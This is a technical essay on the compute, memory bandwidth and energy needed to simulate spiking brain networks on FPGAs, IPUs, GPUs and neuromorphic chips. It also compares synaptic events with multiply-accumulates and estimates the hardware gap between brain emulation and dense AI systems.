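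Counting the whole board rather than the FPGA alone more than doubled Lindqvist and Podobas's figure for energy per synaptic event, from 9 to 21 nanojoules. The board drew 44.9 watts, including parts that the simulation did not use, while the FPGA's own circuits drew 16.3 watts.

Lindqvist and Podobas's measurements seem to imply higher values. Their board drew 44.9 watts and took 8.13 seconds to simulate 10 seconds of brain time, using 365 joules. They report an average of 23 spikes per time step. With 3,880 synapses per neuron, that comes to about 8.9 billion synaptic events over the 10 simulated seconds. The energy per event is then 41 nanojoules for the board and 15 for the FPGA alone. The same calculation reproduces the published figures for neuroAIx and the IPUs. Lindqvist and Podobas may have counted events differently, perhaps by including some of the background spikes. If one counts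 only spikes between the microcircuit's own neurons, the IPUs probably use the least energy per event, even compared with the 15 nanojoules for the FPGA alone.

These differences in measurement could easily produce a twofold or threefold gap between machines, but the gap between the servers (480 nanojoules) and the IPUs (13 nanojoules) is too large to explain that way.

### Memory beside each core

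A conventional processor can wait hundreds of clock cycles for data from main memory. An IPU has no caches. Instead, each of its 1,472 cores has its own 624 kilobytes of fast memory, which takes six cycles to read at any address. Each core runs six threads in turn, executing one instruction from each, so a thread's data arrive by its next turn and the core never waits for its own memory. Scattered addresses, which slow spike delivery on other machines, therefore cause no delay.

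Ordinary GPUs get some of the same benefit from larger caches. Schöfmann and colleagues' list includes three results for a GPU simulator called GeNN, all with random background input. GeNN had a real-time factor of 1.83 on a V100, 0.70 on a Titan RTX and 0.27 on an RTX 4090. The RTX 4090 was nearly seven times as fast as the V100. It has only about 12 per cent more memory bandwidth, but its main cache holds 72 megabytes instead of 6. The microcircuit's ring buffers take up about 19 megabytes, so they fit only in the larger cache. But the cache probably explains only part of the gain, because the Titan RTX was already 2.6 times as fast as the V100 with a cache of the same size, and GeNN itself improved between the tests.

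The IPU's advantage depends on keeping the network on few chips. Four IPUs, the fewest that can hold the microcircuit, simulate it 22.7 times faster than real time. When Schöfmann and colleagues used eight IPUs, which doubled the rated speed, the simulation slowed to at most 15.6 times faster than real time.

At 22.7 times real time, the four IPUs complete each 0.1-millisecond step in 4.4 microseconds. In that time, the cores have to update their neurons, exchange the spikes and deliver them. An average core updates only 13 neurons and processes 16 synaptic events per step. With eight IPUs, it handles half as many of each, but the spikes have to travel between more chips. The extra communication adds more time than the reduced computing saves, so a step takes 6.4 microseconds.

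Conventional servers show a milder version of the same problem. According to the same list, NEST had a real-time factor of 0.67 on one AMD server and 0.53 on two. The second server made the simulation 26 per cent faster but increased the energy per synaptic event from 330 to 480 nanojoules.

Eight IPUs would be better used to run two copies of the microcircuit, each on four chips. Together, the copies would simulate 45 seconds of brain time per second of computing, although neither would run faster. Extra chips can also help with a larger network, because each core has more to do. Schöfmann and colleagues expect them to help most in models that need more work per neuron or whose activity stays within local regions.

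Larger networks are limited mainly by the chips' small memory. An IPU has about 0.9 gigabytes, while the microcircuit's synapses alone need 2.1 gigabytes at 7 bytes per synapse. A widely used model of the visual areas of macaque cortex has 24 billion synapses, which would need 168 gigabytes, or nearly 190 IPUs, not counting ring buffers. A single B200 could hold all of those synapses in its 180 gigabytes of main memory, but it would have to fetch them from outside the chip.

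### An FPGA with most of its arithmetic idle

An FPGA designer decides how much of the chip to use for arithmetic and how much for storage, so a design that works well shows what the simulation needs. Lindqvist and Podobas built twelve families of simulators for the Agilex, an FPGA with 4,510 arithmetic blocks. Most of their designs used less than 10 per cent of these blocks, while many used over 80 per cent of the on-chip memory. The fastest used 4 per cent of the arithmetic blocks and 81 per cent of the memory.

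Speed depended heavily on where the ring buffers were stored. The best design with buffers in external memory had a real-time factor of 4.61, while the best with buffers on the chip reached 0.79, nearly six times faster. The full set of buffers takes up about 20 megabytes, more than the on-chip memory available to the program, so Lindqvist and Podobas had to shrink them.

They solve this by delivering each spike in four parts. The longest delay in the program is 64 time steps, but the buffers have slots for only 16. When a neuron spikes, the program first delivers the spike through synapses with delays of 1 to 16 steps. Sixteen steps later, it delivers the same spike through synapses with delays of 17 to 32 steps, and so on until it has covered all 64. The buffers need only a quarter of the space, but the program has to look up each spike four times.

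They also tried an extreme version that delivered only the inputs needed in the next step. It had to return to each spike 64 times, and its best real-time factor was 1.34. Using more of the scarce memory to avoid repeated lookups was therefore worthwhile.

Changes to the arithmetic had little effect. Storing each neuron's variables in 64 bits instead of 32 increased the number of arithmetic blocks in the fastest design from 4 to 9 per cent of the total, but the real-time factor stayed at 0.79. Updating more neurons at once did not help much either. Lindqvist and Podobas conclude that this simulation would benefit greatly from more on-chip memory but not from more or faster arithmetic units.

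They also expect more complex neurons to run almost as fast, provided they need no more memory and interact in the same way. If so, Izhikevich's model, which needs about three times the FLOP of the simplest neuron, might take little extra time on such a chip. But the more detailed neurons that Cremonesi and Schürmann studied would not get the same benefit, because simulating them required moving much more data as well as doing more arithmetic.

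### Regenerating synapses instead of storing them

Since so much arithmetic capacity goes unused, a program can use some of it to save memory. Suppose a model's rule connects neuron 5 to three randomly chosen neurons out of a thousand. The program draws these targets with a random number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. With seed 5, it might produce targets 412, 87 and 903. The program doesn't have to store these targets, because it can restart the generator with seed 5 whenever neuron 5 spikes and get them again. It can regenerate the weights and delays in the same way.

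James Knight and Thomas Nowotny used this method in 2021 to simulate the macaque model on one high-end GPU. According to *Fast Simulation of a Multi-Area Spiking Network Model of Macaque Cortex* (2022), their simulation outperformed an earlier one on a cluster of conventional processors. The 2022 study instead stored the model's synapses in memory and spread the model over 32 V100 GPUs with 16 gigabytes each. This version ran 2.4 to 3.1 times faster than NEST on a conventional cluster, depending on the model's state of activity. Its simulator can handle synapses that change with learning, unlike the single-GPU version.

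CerebroSim uses regeneration at a much larger scale. For each spike, it calculates a seed from the sending neuron's ID, the group of connections involved, the spike time and several other values. It then regenerates only the synapses whose delay has just ended. Feng and colleagues tested the memory savings on 144 nodes, with a network covering about 0.78 per cent of the brain regions in the model. A more compact index of synapses reduced memory use to 65.0 per cent of the original, and regeneration then reduced it to 21.8 per cent. They report a negligible effect on run time.

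Their random number generator runs on LineShine's matrix units, which spike delivery cannot otherwise use. Each core can perform up to 112 billion operations per second this way. Generating random numbers is one of the few ways a spiking simulation can benefit from these units, which give the chip its high rating, but none of these operations is part of the model's own arithmetic.

The method works only when a simple random rule determines the connections. In the macaque model and in CerebroSim, the data determine the probability that neurons in two groups connect, and any random network with those probabilities is acceptable. A scan of a particular brain would produce a list of individual synapses. No known seed would make a generator reproduce that list, so the program would have to store it. Compressing the list might save memory, but probably much less than using a random rule does.

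Learning causes a similar problem. Once a synapse's weight has changed, it depends on the spikes that have passed through the synapse, so a program can't regenerate it from the original seed. The program could still regenerate the target and delay, but it would have to store the weight, which takes 4 of each synapse's 7 bytes. CerebroSim avoids the problem because its synapses never change. Feng and colleagues left learning out because they think there is too little biological evidence to model it reliably across a whole brain.

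The savings that make the largest simulations easier to run may therefore not work for emulating an individual brain. An estimate based on CerebroSim's memory use would be too low for this purpose by a factor of about three to five, depending on whether the compact index still works.

### Neuromorphic chips and synaptic operations per second

Neuromorphic chips go further than IPUs by handling spikes directly in hardware. They usually place memory beside simple cores and send spikes as small packets. Some also represent a neuron's voltage with an analog circuit instead of calculating it.

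Makers of neuromorphic chips often rate them in synaptic operations per second. In one synaptic operation, which is roughly one synaptic event, the chip looks up a synapse's weight and adds it to the target neuron's input. This rating includes fetching the weight from memory, which a FLOP/s rating does not, so it is a better unit for spiking simulations. However, it is still a maximum rate, and it does not show how large a network the chip can hold.

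Hala Point, a system that Intel announced in 2024, has a high enough rated speed to simulate a human-sized network in real time, but it can't hold enough synapses. Intel rates its 1,152 Loihi 2 chips at a combined 380 trillion synaptic operations per second with 8-bit weights, and a human-sized network has 100 to 300 trillion synaptic events per second. Intel gives the system's capacity as 128 billion synapses, about one eight-hundredth of the 100 trillion in CerebroSim. Hala Point would reach its rated speed only if its synapses each carried an average of about 3,000 spikes per second, roughly 900 times the firing rate in the microcircuit.

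Hala Point's connections are also sparse. At full capacity, it has 1.15 billion neurons with an average of about 110 synapses each, compared with 3,880 in the microcircuit. Its designers can use fewer neurons with more synapses each, but at a realistic 3,880 synapses per neuron, its 128 billion synapses would be enough for only about 33 million neurons.

Older neuromorphic systems have similar limits. BrainScaleS-2, an analog chip, allows 256 synapses per neuron circuit and 131,072 per chip. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the microcircuit would need more than 2,000 of these chips. The first BrainScaleS system allowed 250 synapses per neuron when using all its 4 million neurons. According to the 2022 macaque study, neuromorphic systems often slow down considerably once each neuron has several thousand synapses, as in real cortex.

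The hardware can also restrict precision and timing. Loihi 1 and IBM's TrueNorth limit the number of bits per weight, the delays and the kinds of neuron a program can use. SpiNNaker 1 was built for time steps of 1 millisecond, which is why it was so slow when it first ran the microcircuit with steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Analog chips also have electrical noise, and small manufacturing differences make two circuits with the same settings behave slightly differently.

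Newer chips remove some of these restrictions. Loihi 2 lets users program their own neuron models, and SpiNNaker2 has floating-point hardware in its cores and special circuits for exponentials and random numbers. But neither chip appears in Schöfmann and colleagues' 2026 list of microcircuit results, so they are hard to compare with the machines above.

The IPU results can at least be converted into the same unit. At 22.7 times real time, four IPUs process about 22 billion synaptic events per second, or 5.4 billion per chip. Intel's rating for Hala Point works out at 330 billion per chip, 60 times as many. The IPU figure was measured on a network with realistic connectivity, whereas Intel's is a manufacturer's maximum. Judging by SpiNNaker 1's first attempt at the microcircuit, a real simulation would probably fall well short of that maximum.

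### Is arithmetic still growing faster than memory bandwidth?

Amir Gholami and colleagues estimated in the 2024 paper *AI and Memory Wall* that, over two decades, the rated speed of server hardware had grown by a factor of about 3.0 every two years, while memory bandwidth had grown by a factor of 1.6 and the bandwidth of links between chips by a factor of 1.4.

Over ten years, these rates compound to factors of 243 for rated speed, 10.5 for memory bandwidth and 5.4 for the links between chips. Rated speed therefore outgrows memory bandwidth by a factor of 23 and the links by a factor of 45. For any program slowed by memory or communication, a forecast based only on FLOP/s becomes more optimistic every year.

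Suppose a brain simulation must run a thousand times faster than it does on today's machine to reach real time. If its speed grows in line with the rated speed of hardware, that would take about 13 years. If it grows in line with memory bandwidth, it would take 29 years, and with the speed of the links between chips, 41 years. These figures assume that nobody improves the software or buys more chips, so they are not predictions. But they show how much a date like those in the 2008 roadmap depends on the choice of hardware trend.

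NVIDIA's recent chips have not followed the pattern. The table compares NVIDIA's ratings for the B200 and the Rubin GPU, which comes about two years later.

| | Long-run growth in two years | From B200 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Rated speed, 16-bit matrices | 3.0 (all server hardware) | 1.8 |
| Rated speed, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | – | 1.7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 | 2.75 |
| Bandwidth of links between GPUs | 1.4 | 2.0 |

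Between these two GPUs, memory bandwidth grew faster than 16-bit and 32-bit speed. One likely reason is that language models are often memory-bound when they generate text, so the companies that run them will pay for bandwidth. Spiking simulations benefit from the extra bandwidth too, even though hardly anyone designs chips for them.

Manufacturers increasingly quote headline speeds for lower-precision arithmetic. NVIDIA rates Rubin at up to 50 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 4-bit numbers, more than five times the B200's rating on full matrices. By that measure, arithmetic speed is still growing much faster than bandwidth, but a spiking simulation cannot use the matrix units that reach this speed.

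Supercomputers for scientific work have stayed closer to the long-run trend. A LineShine node has 36 times the rated 64-bit speed of a node of Fugaku, a 2020 machine, but only about 8 times the memory bandwidth. The trend would predict factors of 27 and 4 over six years. The comparison is rough because the machines have different designers, but the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth clearly widened from one to the other.

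The error in a forecast therefore depends on which rating it uses. Someone using the 4-bit rating would expect a memory-bound simulation to run more than five times as fast on Rubin as on a B200, while someone using the 16-bit rating would expect 1.8 times. The bandwidth allows up to 2.75 times, so the first forecast is too high and the second is too low.

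## Is one synaptic event worth one multiply-accumulate?

A synaptic event adds a stored weight to a neuron's input, while a multiply-accumulate multiplies the weight by another number before adding it. Treating a brain's 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second as equal to a chip's 10¹⁴ multiply-accumulates per second assumes that one event is equivalent to one multiply-accumulate. Whether that is fair depends on whether we are comparing the energy each operation takes, the number of bits it handles, or how much it contributes to the result.

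### Why spikes look cheap on paper

Engineers have trained spiking networks to do the same tasks as conventional ones, such as classifying images, largely in the hope of saving energy. Suppose an input of 0.7 reaches a neuron through a synapse with a weight of 0.2. A conventional network multiplies the two and adds 0.14 to the neuron's total. In a spiking network, the program adds 0.2 if a spike arrives and does nothing otherwise.

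Papers on spiking networks often estimate the energy saving from two figures in a 2014 survey by the engineer Mark Horowitz. On a chip with 45-nanometre circuits, adding two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes about 0.9 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a multiply-accumulate takes about 4.6. The usual method is to count the operations in each network, multiply each count by the matching figure, and divide one total by the other.

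*Attacking the Spike* (2022), a study of the security of spiking networks, gives a typical example in an appendix. One of its spiking networks performs 0.41 additions for every multiply-accumulate in the conventional version, so the conventional network is estimated to use about 12.6 times as much energy (4.6 / (0.41 × 0.9)). Another performs 2.87 additions per multiply-accumulate, which gives a ratio of 1.8. By this method, a spiking network is estimated to use less energy than the conventional version whenever it performs fewer than 5.1 additions per multiply-accumulate.

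The calculation leaves out the energy both kinds of network use to fetch each weight from memory. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) puts the energy of reading 64 bits from off-chip memory at about 1,300 picojoules. At that rate, fetching a 32-bit weight takes 650 picojoules. The totals become about 651 picojoules for the addition and 655 for the multiply-accumulate, so the fivefold advantage shrinks to less than 1 per cent.

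Accessing memory on the chip takes much less energy, but it still matters. In *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs and SNNs*, Kranzlmüller, Esser and Kutyniok (2026) assume that a multiplication takes four times as much energy as an addition, and a memory access five times as much. They count four memory accesses per multiply-accumulate and three per spike addition, which gives 25 units of energy against 16. The ratio falls from 5.1 to 1.6.

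Spiking networks also need memory accesses that conventional ones avoid. Their neurons keep a voltage from one time step to the next, and *To Spike or Not To Spike* (2023) points out that the extra accesses needed to update it can cancel the gain from avoiding multiplication. Conventional networks can also fetch a weight once and use it many times. *Sustainable AI* (2025), a survey of the mathematics of spiking networks, explains that event-driven programs cannot plan such reuse because the spikes and their order are not known in advance.

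*Attacking the Spike* calls its estimate pessimistic because neuromorphic chips also save energy on data movement. That could be true for a particular chip, but in the usual calculation the advantage comes entirely from the arithmetic, which is a very small part of the total energy.

### Spike rates at which spiking networks save energy

Dampfhoffer, Mesquida and colleagues (2023), in *Are SNNs really more energy-efficient than ANNs?*, compared event-driven spiking hardware with conventional hardware that reuses data and skips zeros. They found that the simplest spiking neurons can compete on energy use when a synapse carries fewer than 0.15 to 1.38 spikes per inference (the processing of one input, such as one image). The threshold depends on how efficient the conventional hardware is.

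Castagnetti, Pegatoquet and Miramond (2025) estimate in *All in One Timestep* that synaptic additions account for only 1 per cent of the energy used by a spiking version of VGG16, an image classifier. If each addition took 5.1 times as much energy, as a multiply-accumulate does, the total would rise by about 4 per cent. Spiking networks on digital hardware save energy mainly by doing nothing when there is no spike, and avoiding multiplication saves very little.

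Yan and colleagues make a more controlled comparison. They pair each spiking network with a conventional "twin" that has the same structure and weights but sends small whole numbers instead of spikes. Over five time steps, a spiking neuron can emit zero to five spikes, which gives six possible outputs. A 3-bit number has eight possible values, so the twin can represent any of these outputs with one such number and do the same work in a single pass.

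They then add up the energy for arithmetic, reading weights, updating voltages and moving data between cores. On the neuromorphic hardware they consider typical, sending a one-bit spike to a neighbouring core takes 3 picojoules, while adding its weight takes about 0.05. The spike rate is the share of time steps in which an average input spikes, and the table gives the highest rate at which the spiking network still uses less energy than its twin. Each neuron has 4,096 inputs, and the twin skips the 80 per cent of its inputs that are zero. The last column is the spike rate multiplied by the number of time steps, which gives the average number of spikes per input.

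| Time steps per inference | Bits per weight | Highest spike rate | Spikes per synapse per inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 29.7% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 8 | 12.3% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.2% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 4 | 5.7% | 0.29 |

The permitted spike rate falls steeply as the number of steps grows, but the permitted number of spikes per synapse stays at about 0.25 to 0.3. This is near the low end of the range that Dampfhoffer and colleagues found by a different method.

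Yan and colleagues also tested how much the 5.7 per cent threshold depends on their assumptions. Raising or lowering the energy for moving data by half gave thresholds between 3.4 and 10.8 per cent. The same changes to the energy of an addition or a multiply-accumulate shifted the threshold by at most 0.05 percentage points. These two energies are central to the usual calculation, but they have almost no effect on which network uses less energy.

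Few of the trained networks they measured met the conditions. With three time steps, a spiking version of VGG16 classifying a standard set of small images used 1.3 per cent less energy than its non-spiking counterpart. It used 41 per cent more with five time steps and 124 per cent more with seven. A spiking version of the language model Llama-2 7B, with 15 time steps, used 3.8 times as much energy as its non-spiking counterpart.

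Other ways of using spikes can take less energy. When Yan and colleagues represented each number by the time of a single spike instead of by a count of spikes, the calculated energy for VGG16 on the same images was lower than the twin's in five of six cases. Even with the count-based method, the spiking versions of VGG16 would use less energy in all 12 cases if moving spikes took no more energy per bit than moving dense data. Castagnetti and colleagues use only one time step and let each spike carry a small number, which makes it quite close to an ordinary activation, and they estimate a threefold saving over an equivalent conventional network.

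Kranzlmüller and colleagues reach a conclusion more favourable to spikes. They match networks by the number of regions into which each could divide its possible inputs, a theoretical measure of how complicated a function each can represent. By this measure, conventional networks are more efficient only in specific regimes. But the comparison uses upper limits that real networks may not reach, and it makes the conventional network deeper as the input sequence gets longer. When they counted regions in small, randomly initialised networks, the count grew much faster with width in the conventional ones. I would therefore give their theoretical thresholds less weight than the comparison of trained twins.

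Energy estimates for one kind of hardware are also hard to apply to another. *Energy efficiency analysis of Spiking Neural Networks for space applications* (2025) notes that conventional networks run very efficiently on GPUs when inputs can be batched but may be almost impossible to run on neuromorphic chips, while spiking networks have the opposite problem. In *Are SNNs Truly Energy-efficient?*, Bhattacharjee, Yin and colleagues (2023) tested spiking networks on models of two accelerators and found that the usual estimates differed greatly from the energy gains on realistic hardware. In *EFLOP*, Narduzzi, Zenke and colleagues propose a new measure of the computing resources both kinds of network use, because existing measures fail to predict the resources sparse networks need on hardware that works in time steps.

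### What carries over to emulation

All these networks learned to perform tasks rather than emulate a brain, and the thresholds don't apply to emulations. In the cortical microcircuit, an average synapse carries a spike in 0.03 per cent of time steps, far below 5.7 per cent. Over a second, though, it carries 3.2 spikes, more than ten times the break-even number in the table. An emulation runs continuously, so there is no single inference over which to count spikes. The twins also preserve only the number of spikes, while an emulation may need to reproduce their timing.

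The method of accounting does apply to simulators, because a simulator, like a spiking classifier, has to read the weight, update a stored value and advance every neuron at each step. Schöfmann and colleagues measured 13 nanojoules per synaptic event on their IPUs, over 14,000 times the 0.9 picojoules for an addition. An addition would take less than that on their chips, which use newer circuits. Multiplying the number of synaptic events in a brain by 0.9 picojoules would therefore badly underestimate the energy needed to simulate them.

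### Precision and rated speed

The number of bits an operation handles affects both how much energy it uses and how fast a chip can perform it. NVIDIA rates the same B200 at five very different speeds. The chip's memory bandwidth allows 530 billion additions per second for spike delivery, and the last column of the table shows that figure divided by each rating.

| Bits per number | Rated speed, trillion FLOP/s | Ceiling on spike delivery, share of rating |
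|---|---|---|
| 64 | about 37 | 1.4% |
| 32, ordinary arithmetic | 75 | 0.7% |
| 16, full matrices | 2,250 | 0.024% |
| 8, full matrices | 4,500 | 0.012% |
| 4, full matrices | 9,000 | 0.006% |

The highest rating is about 240 times the lowest. Much of that difference comes from the matrix units, which account for most of the increase between the 32-bit and 16-bit ratings. Someone who divides a brain estimate by the 4-bit rating assumes that the program consists of matrix multiplications and that 4 bits of precision are enough.

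Published simulations mostly use 32 or 64 bits, but they may not need that many. The microcircuit, for example, passed statistical tests with 16-bit weights. For these tests, Schöfmann and colleagues compared 15 minutes of its activity with a NEST run on how often neurons fired, how regular the gaps between spikes were and how strongly neurons' activity was correlated.

The 16-bit version used stochastic rounding, which helps with a common problem at low precision, the loss of small additions to a large total. Near 1,000, the 16-bit numbers on these chips are 0.5 apart. If a program adds 0.1 to 1,000, ordinary rounding returns 1,000, no matter how many times the program repeats the addition. Stochastic rounding returns 1,000.5 one time in five and 1,000 otherwise, so the total is right on average.

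These tests compare statistics, so a network can pass them even if its individual spikes come at different times. Passing them is probably enough for studying a typical piece of cortex. It is weaker evidence about an emulation of one person's brain, because small differences between synapses might store memories and the test network did not learn. Carlsmith's guess of 8 bits for synapses would need separate tests.

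Lower precision also helps spiking simulations less than it helps dense networks. Schöfmann and colleagues report speeds only for 32-bit weights, because halving the weights saved memory but no time. The chip's smallest memory word is 32 bits and the program delivers spikes one at a time, so the extra work of extracting a 16-bit weight cancelled the gain. On a chip limited by memory bandwidth, using 16 bits for both weights and ring buffers would speed up spike delivery by a factor of at most 1.7. On a B200, a dense network runs up to 30 times faster when it switches from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit matrix arithmetic.

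### How many spikes replace one multiplication?

Yan and colleagues trained pairs of spiking and conventional networks that do the same task almost equally well, which allows a rough comparison of useful work. The spiking VGG16 runs for five time steps with a spike rate of 7.1 per cent per step, which gives 0.355 synaptic events per synapse for each image. In its conventional counterpart, 19.9 per cent of the activations are not zero, so it needs 0.199 multiply-accumulates per synapse if it skips the zeros. In this pair, one multiply-accumulate therefore does the work of about 1.8 synaptic events.

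For a language task with 15 time steps, the same calculation gives 7.6 events, because the spiking network needs several spikes to transmit a number that its twin sends all at once. A program that multiplies full matrices without skipping zeros instead performs one multiply-accumulate per synapse for the VGG16 image, or 2.8 for each synaptic event.

A synaptic event in these networks is therefore worth somewhat less than one useful multiply-accumulate. But engineers designed the networks' neurons to be simple, and a synaptic event in a real cortical neuron may do much more computation.

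### A deep network in place of one neuron

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London investigated this in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). They used a detailed computer model of a rat pyramidal neuron, the main type of excitatory neuron in the cortex. The model includes the neuron's branches and ion channels and receives input through 1,278 synapses. They gave it random patterns of input spikes, recorded its voltage and output spikes, and trained artificial neural networks to predict both from the input, millisecond by millisecond.

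They found that a good match took a network of five to eight layers. One of their best had seven layers of 128 units and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. It predicted spikes with a score of about 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score is the probability that the network rates a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike higher than a randomly chosen one without.

A score of 0.99 is impressive, but it doesn't make the network an exact copy of the neuron. Suppose the neuron fires once per second. If the network wrongly predicted a spike in 1 per cent of the other 999 milliseconds, it would produce about ten false spikes for each real one. It could do this and still score 0.99, although a user can reduce false spikes by accepting more missed ones.

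When Beniaguev and his co-authors did the same with an integrate-and-fire neuron, a network with a single hidden unit was enough. The detailed neuron needed a deeper network mostly because of its NMDA receptors, which pass much more current when the membrane around them is already excited. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on recent activity at neighbouring synapses. Without these receptors, a network with one hidden layer could match the detailed neuron.

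The size of the seven-layer network gives an estimate of its operations. If the layers share the 153 milliseconds about equally, each unit takes in roughly 23 milliseconds of signals from the layer below:

- the first layer needs 1,278 × 128 × 23, or about 3.8 million multiply-accumulates per millisecond;
- the other six need 128 × 128 × 23 each, or about 2.3 million together.

The total is 6 million multiply-accumulates per millisecond, or 6 × 10⁹ (1.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP) per simulated second. Dividing the 153 milliseconds differently would give between 3 and 25 million per millisecond. At 1.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per neuron per simulated second, 86 billion neurons would need about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought there was less than a 10 per cent chance that performing the brain's tasks would require more than that.

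The network does not save arithmetic. Cremonesi and Schürmann's branched neuron, a different model, takes 8.5 × 10⁹ FLOP per simulated second, slightly less than the network that replaces such a neuron. However, the original simulation is memory-bound, whereas the network multiplies matrices. A thousand neurons of the same shape could share one set of weights, so a chip could use each fetched weight a thousand times. *Ultrafast Simulation of Large-Scale Neocortical Microcircuitry with Biophysically Realistic Neurons* (Oláh, Pedersen and Rowan, 2022) reports that a similar replacement ran orders of magnitude faster than conventional simulation.

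### Smaller replacements

As with the networks that predict retinal cells, a large replacement doesn't prove that a smaller one would fail. The seven-layer network does some unnecessary work, because its first layer accounts for over 60 per cent of its operations, and about 99.9 per cent of that layer's input values are zeros if each input spikes once per second.

*The ELM Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a much smaller replacement. The model has a few internal variables that decay slowly, at different speeds, and it combines its inputs in two stages. It matched the same detailed neuron with fewer than 10,000 trained parameters, while the earlier network needed millions. If the model uses each parameter about once per millisecond, it performs 10⁷ multiply-accumulates per simulated second, 600 times fewer than the seven-layer network.

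The table shows these counts converted to multiply-accumulates per synaptic event. The figures for the two replacements are based on an assumed rate of one spike per second at each of the 1,278 synapses. The microcircuit figure is all the arithmetic in the model, including neuron updates, divided by the number of events.

| What does the work of one synaptic event | Multiply-accumulates per event |
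|---|---|
| Conventional twin of a trained spiking network, skipping zeros, 3 to 15 time steps | 0.13 to 0.74 |
| Integrate-and-fire neuron in the microcircuit | 2.5 to 4.5 |
| ELM replacement for a detailed neuron | about 8,000 |
| Seven-layer replacement for the same neuron | about 5 million |

### Does the detail do useful work?

One can read the large numbers at the bottom of the table as evidence that a biological synaptic event does far more than a multiply-accumulate. Interactions between neighbouring synapses let a single neuron respond to combinations of inputs, which takes several layers in an ordinary network. If the brain relies on this, equating 10¹⁴ synaptic events with 10¹⁴ multiply-accumulates greatly understates what the brain can do. Spieler and colleagues offer some support by showing that neurons with this kind of internal machinery can be useful. They trained larger versions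 of their neuron on tasks that require remembering long sequences, and these did better than a classic transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

The same numbers could also reflect the computation needed to copy details that the task doesn't need. A pocket calculator might perform a few multiplications per second, yet simulating the voltage in each of its transistors could take billions of operations per second. Those billions wouldn't measure the calculator's useful work. Beniaguev and his co-authors trained their networks to predict a neuron's response to random inputs, and much of that response might make no difference to what an animal perceives or does. The 600-fold reduction in the ELM neuron shows how much of the original figure came from the choice of model used to replace the neuron.

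I find the second reading more persuasive for the figure of 5 million, but neither study shows how far below 8,000 the useful number lies. To find out, researchers could take a network of detailed neurons that performs a task the way a brain does and simplify the neurons until performance dropped, but no such network exists at the scale of a brain. The question is easier for an emulation, because if the chosen level of detail includes NMDA receptors, the program has to compute their effects whether or not they help with any task.

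## How far does the gap move when machines are compared instead of operation counts?

A point-neuron emulation of a human brain needs about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with time steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Carlsmith's best guess for a system that does the brain's tasks is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the emulation needs five times as many operations. To find the number of machines for either one, divide its operations per second by the useful speed of one machine:

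machines needed = operations per second / (rated speed × utilisation)

If both programs run on the same kind of machine, the rated speed cancels out:

ratio of machines = ratio of operation counts × (utilisation of the dense system / utilisation of the emulation)

The table works this out for B200 GPUs, which NVIDIA rates at 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for full 16-bit matrices.

| Utilisation, dense system | Utilisation, emulation | B200s, dense system | B200s, emulation | Gap |
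|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.4 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 40% | 1% | 1.1 | 220 | 200 |
| 40% | 0.1% | 1.1 | 2,200 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 44 | 220 | 5 |

Forty per cent is within the range of recent training runs, but a system in use would reach it only when it had a lot of work to process at once. CerebroSim reported roughly 1 per cent for the emulation, but on a machine with far more memory bandwidth relative to its rated speed than a B200. On a B200, memory traffic would limit the cortical microcircuit to between 0.05 and 0.5 per cent. For GPUs, 2,000 is therefore a better estimate than 200.

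In the last row, the dense system serves only one user, so it loses its main advantage, which is sharing each weight it fetches among many users. Even 1 per cent is too high, because a B200 generating one token at a time can't exceed 0.36 per cent. With 0.36 per cent for the dense system and 0.1 per cent for the emulation, the gap is 18.

### Matching the two utilisations

Both utilisations must be fractions of the same chip's rated speed at the same precision. Suppose a spiking simulation could reach 1.6 per cent of a B200's ordinary 32-bit speed, and a dense network reaches 40 per cent of its 16-bit matrix speed. The 16-bit rating is 30 times the 32-bit one, so the simulation reaches 0.053 per cent of the 16-bit rating, and the formula gives a gap of about 3,750. Using the 1.6 per cent figure without converting it would give a gap of 125.

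If the two programs run on different machines, it is better to compare prices or power. In Carlsmith's examples, a V100 GPU provides 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for about $10,000, and the Fugaku supercomputer provides 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for about $1 billion. A rated FLOP/s therefore costs 25 times as much on Fugaku, partly because the $1 billion includes development and partly because supercomputers are built for higher precision. A price comparison between an emulation on Fugaku and a dense network on V100s would have to include that factor of 25 too.

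The utilisation must also cover the same operations as the estimate, which here means only the minimum arithmetic for neurons and synapses.

### The anchor is more uncertain than the correction

Carlsmith's range for the brain's tasks is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The next table keeps the emulation at 5 × 10¹⁵ and changes only the functional anchor.

| Functional anchor, FLOP/s | Gap in operations | Gap in machines, 40% against 1% | Gap in machines, 40% against 0.1% |
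|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 500 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 0.05 | 2 | 20 |

The anchor's range spans a factor of 10,000, while the correction multiplies the gap by 40 or 400, so better knowledge of utilisation would leave most of the uncertainty in place. The correction can still reverse the comparison, though. With an anchor of 10¹⁷, the emulation needs only a twentieth of the operations but 2 to 20 times as many machines.

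### What the human-sized runs imply

Two published runs include a real-time factor, which can be used to check the utilisations above. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model of the human cerebellum by Yamazaki and colleagues, with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. It ran on Japan's K computer, rated at 11.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and took 578 seconds to simulate one second. Running it in real time would take a machine rated at about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even if the program scaled perfectly. Dividing 5 × 10¹⁵ by that rating gives an effective utilisation of 0.08 per cent. If a dense system reached 40 per cent utilisation on the same machine, the gap would be about 2,600.

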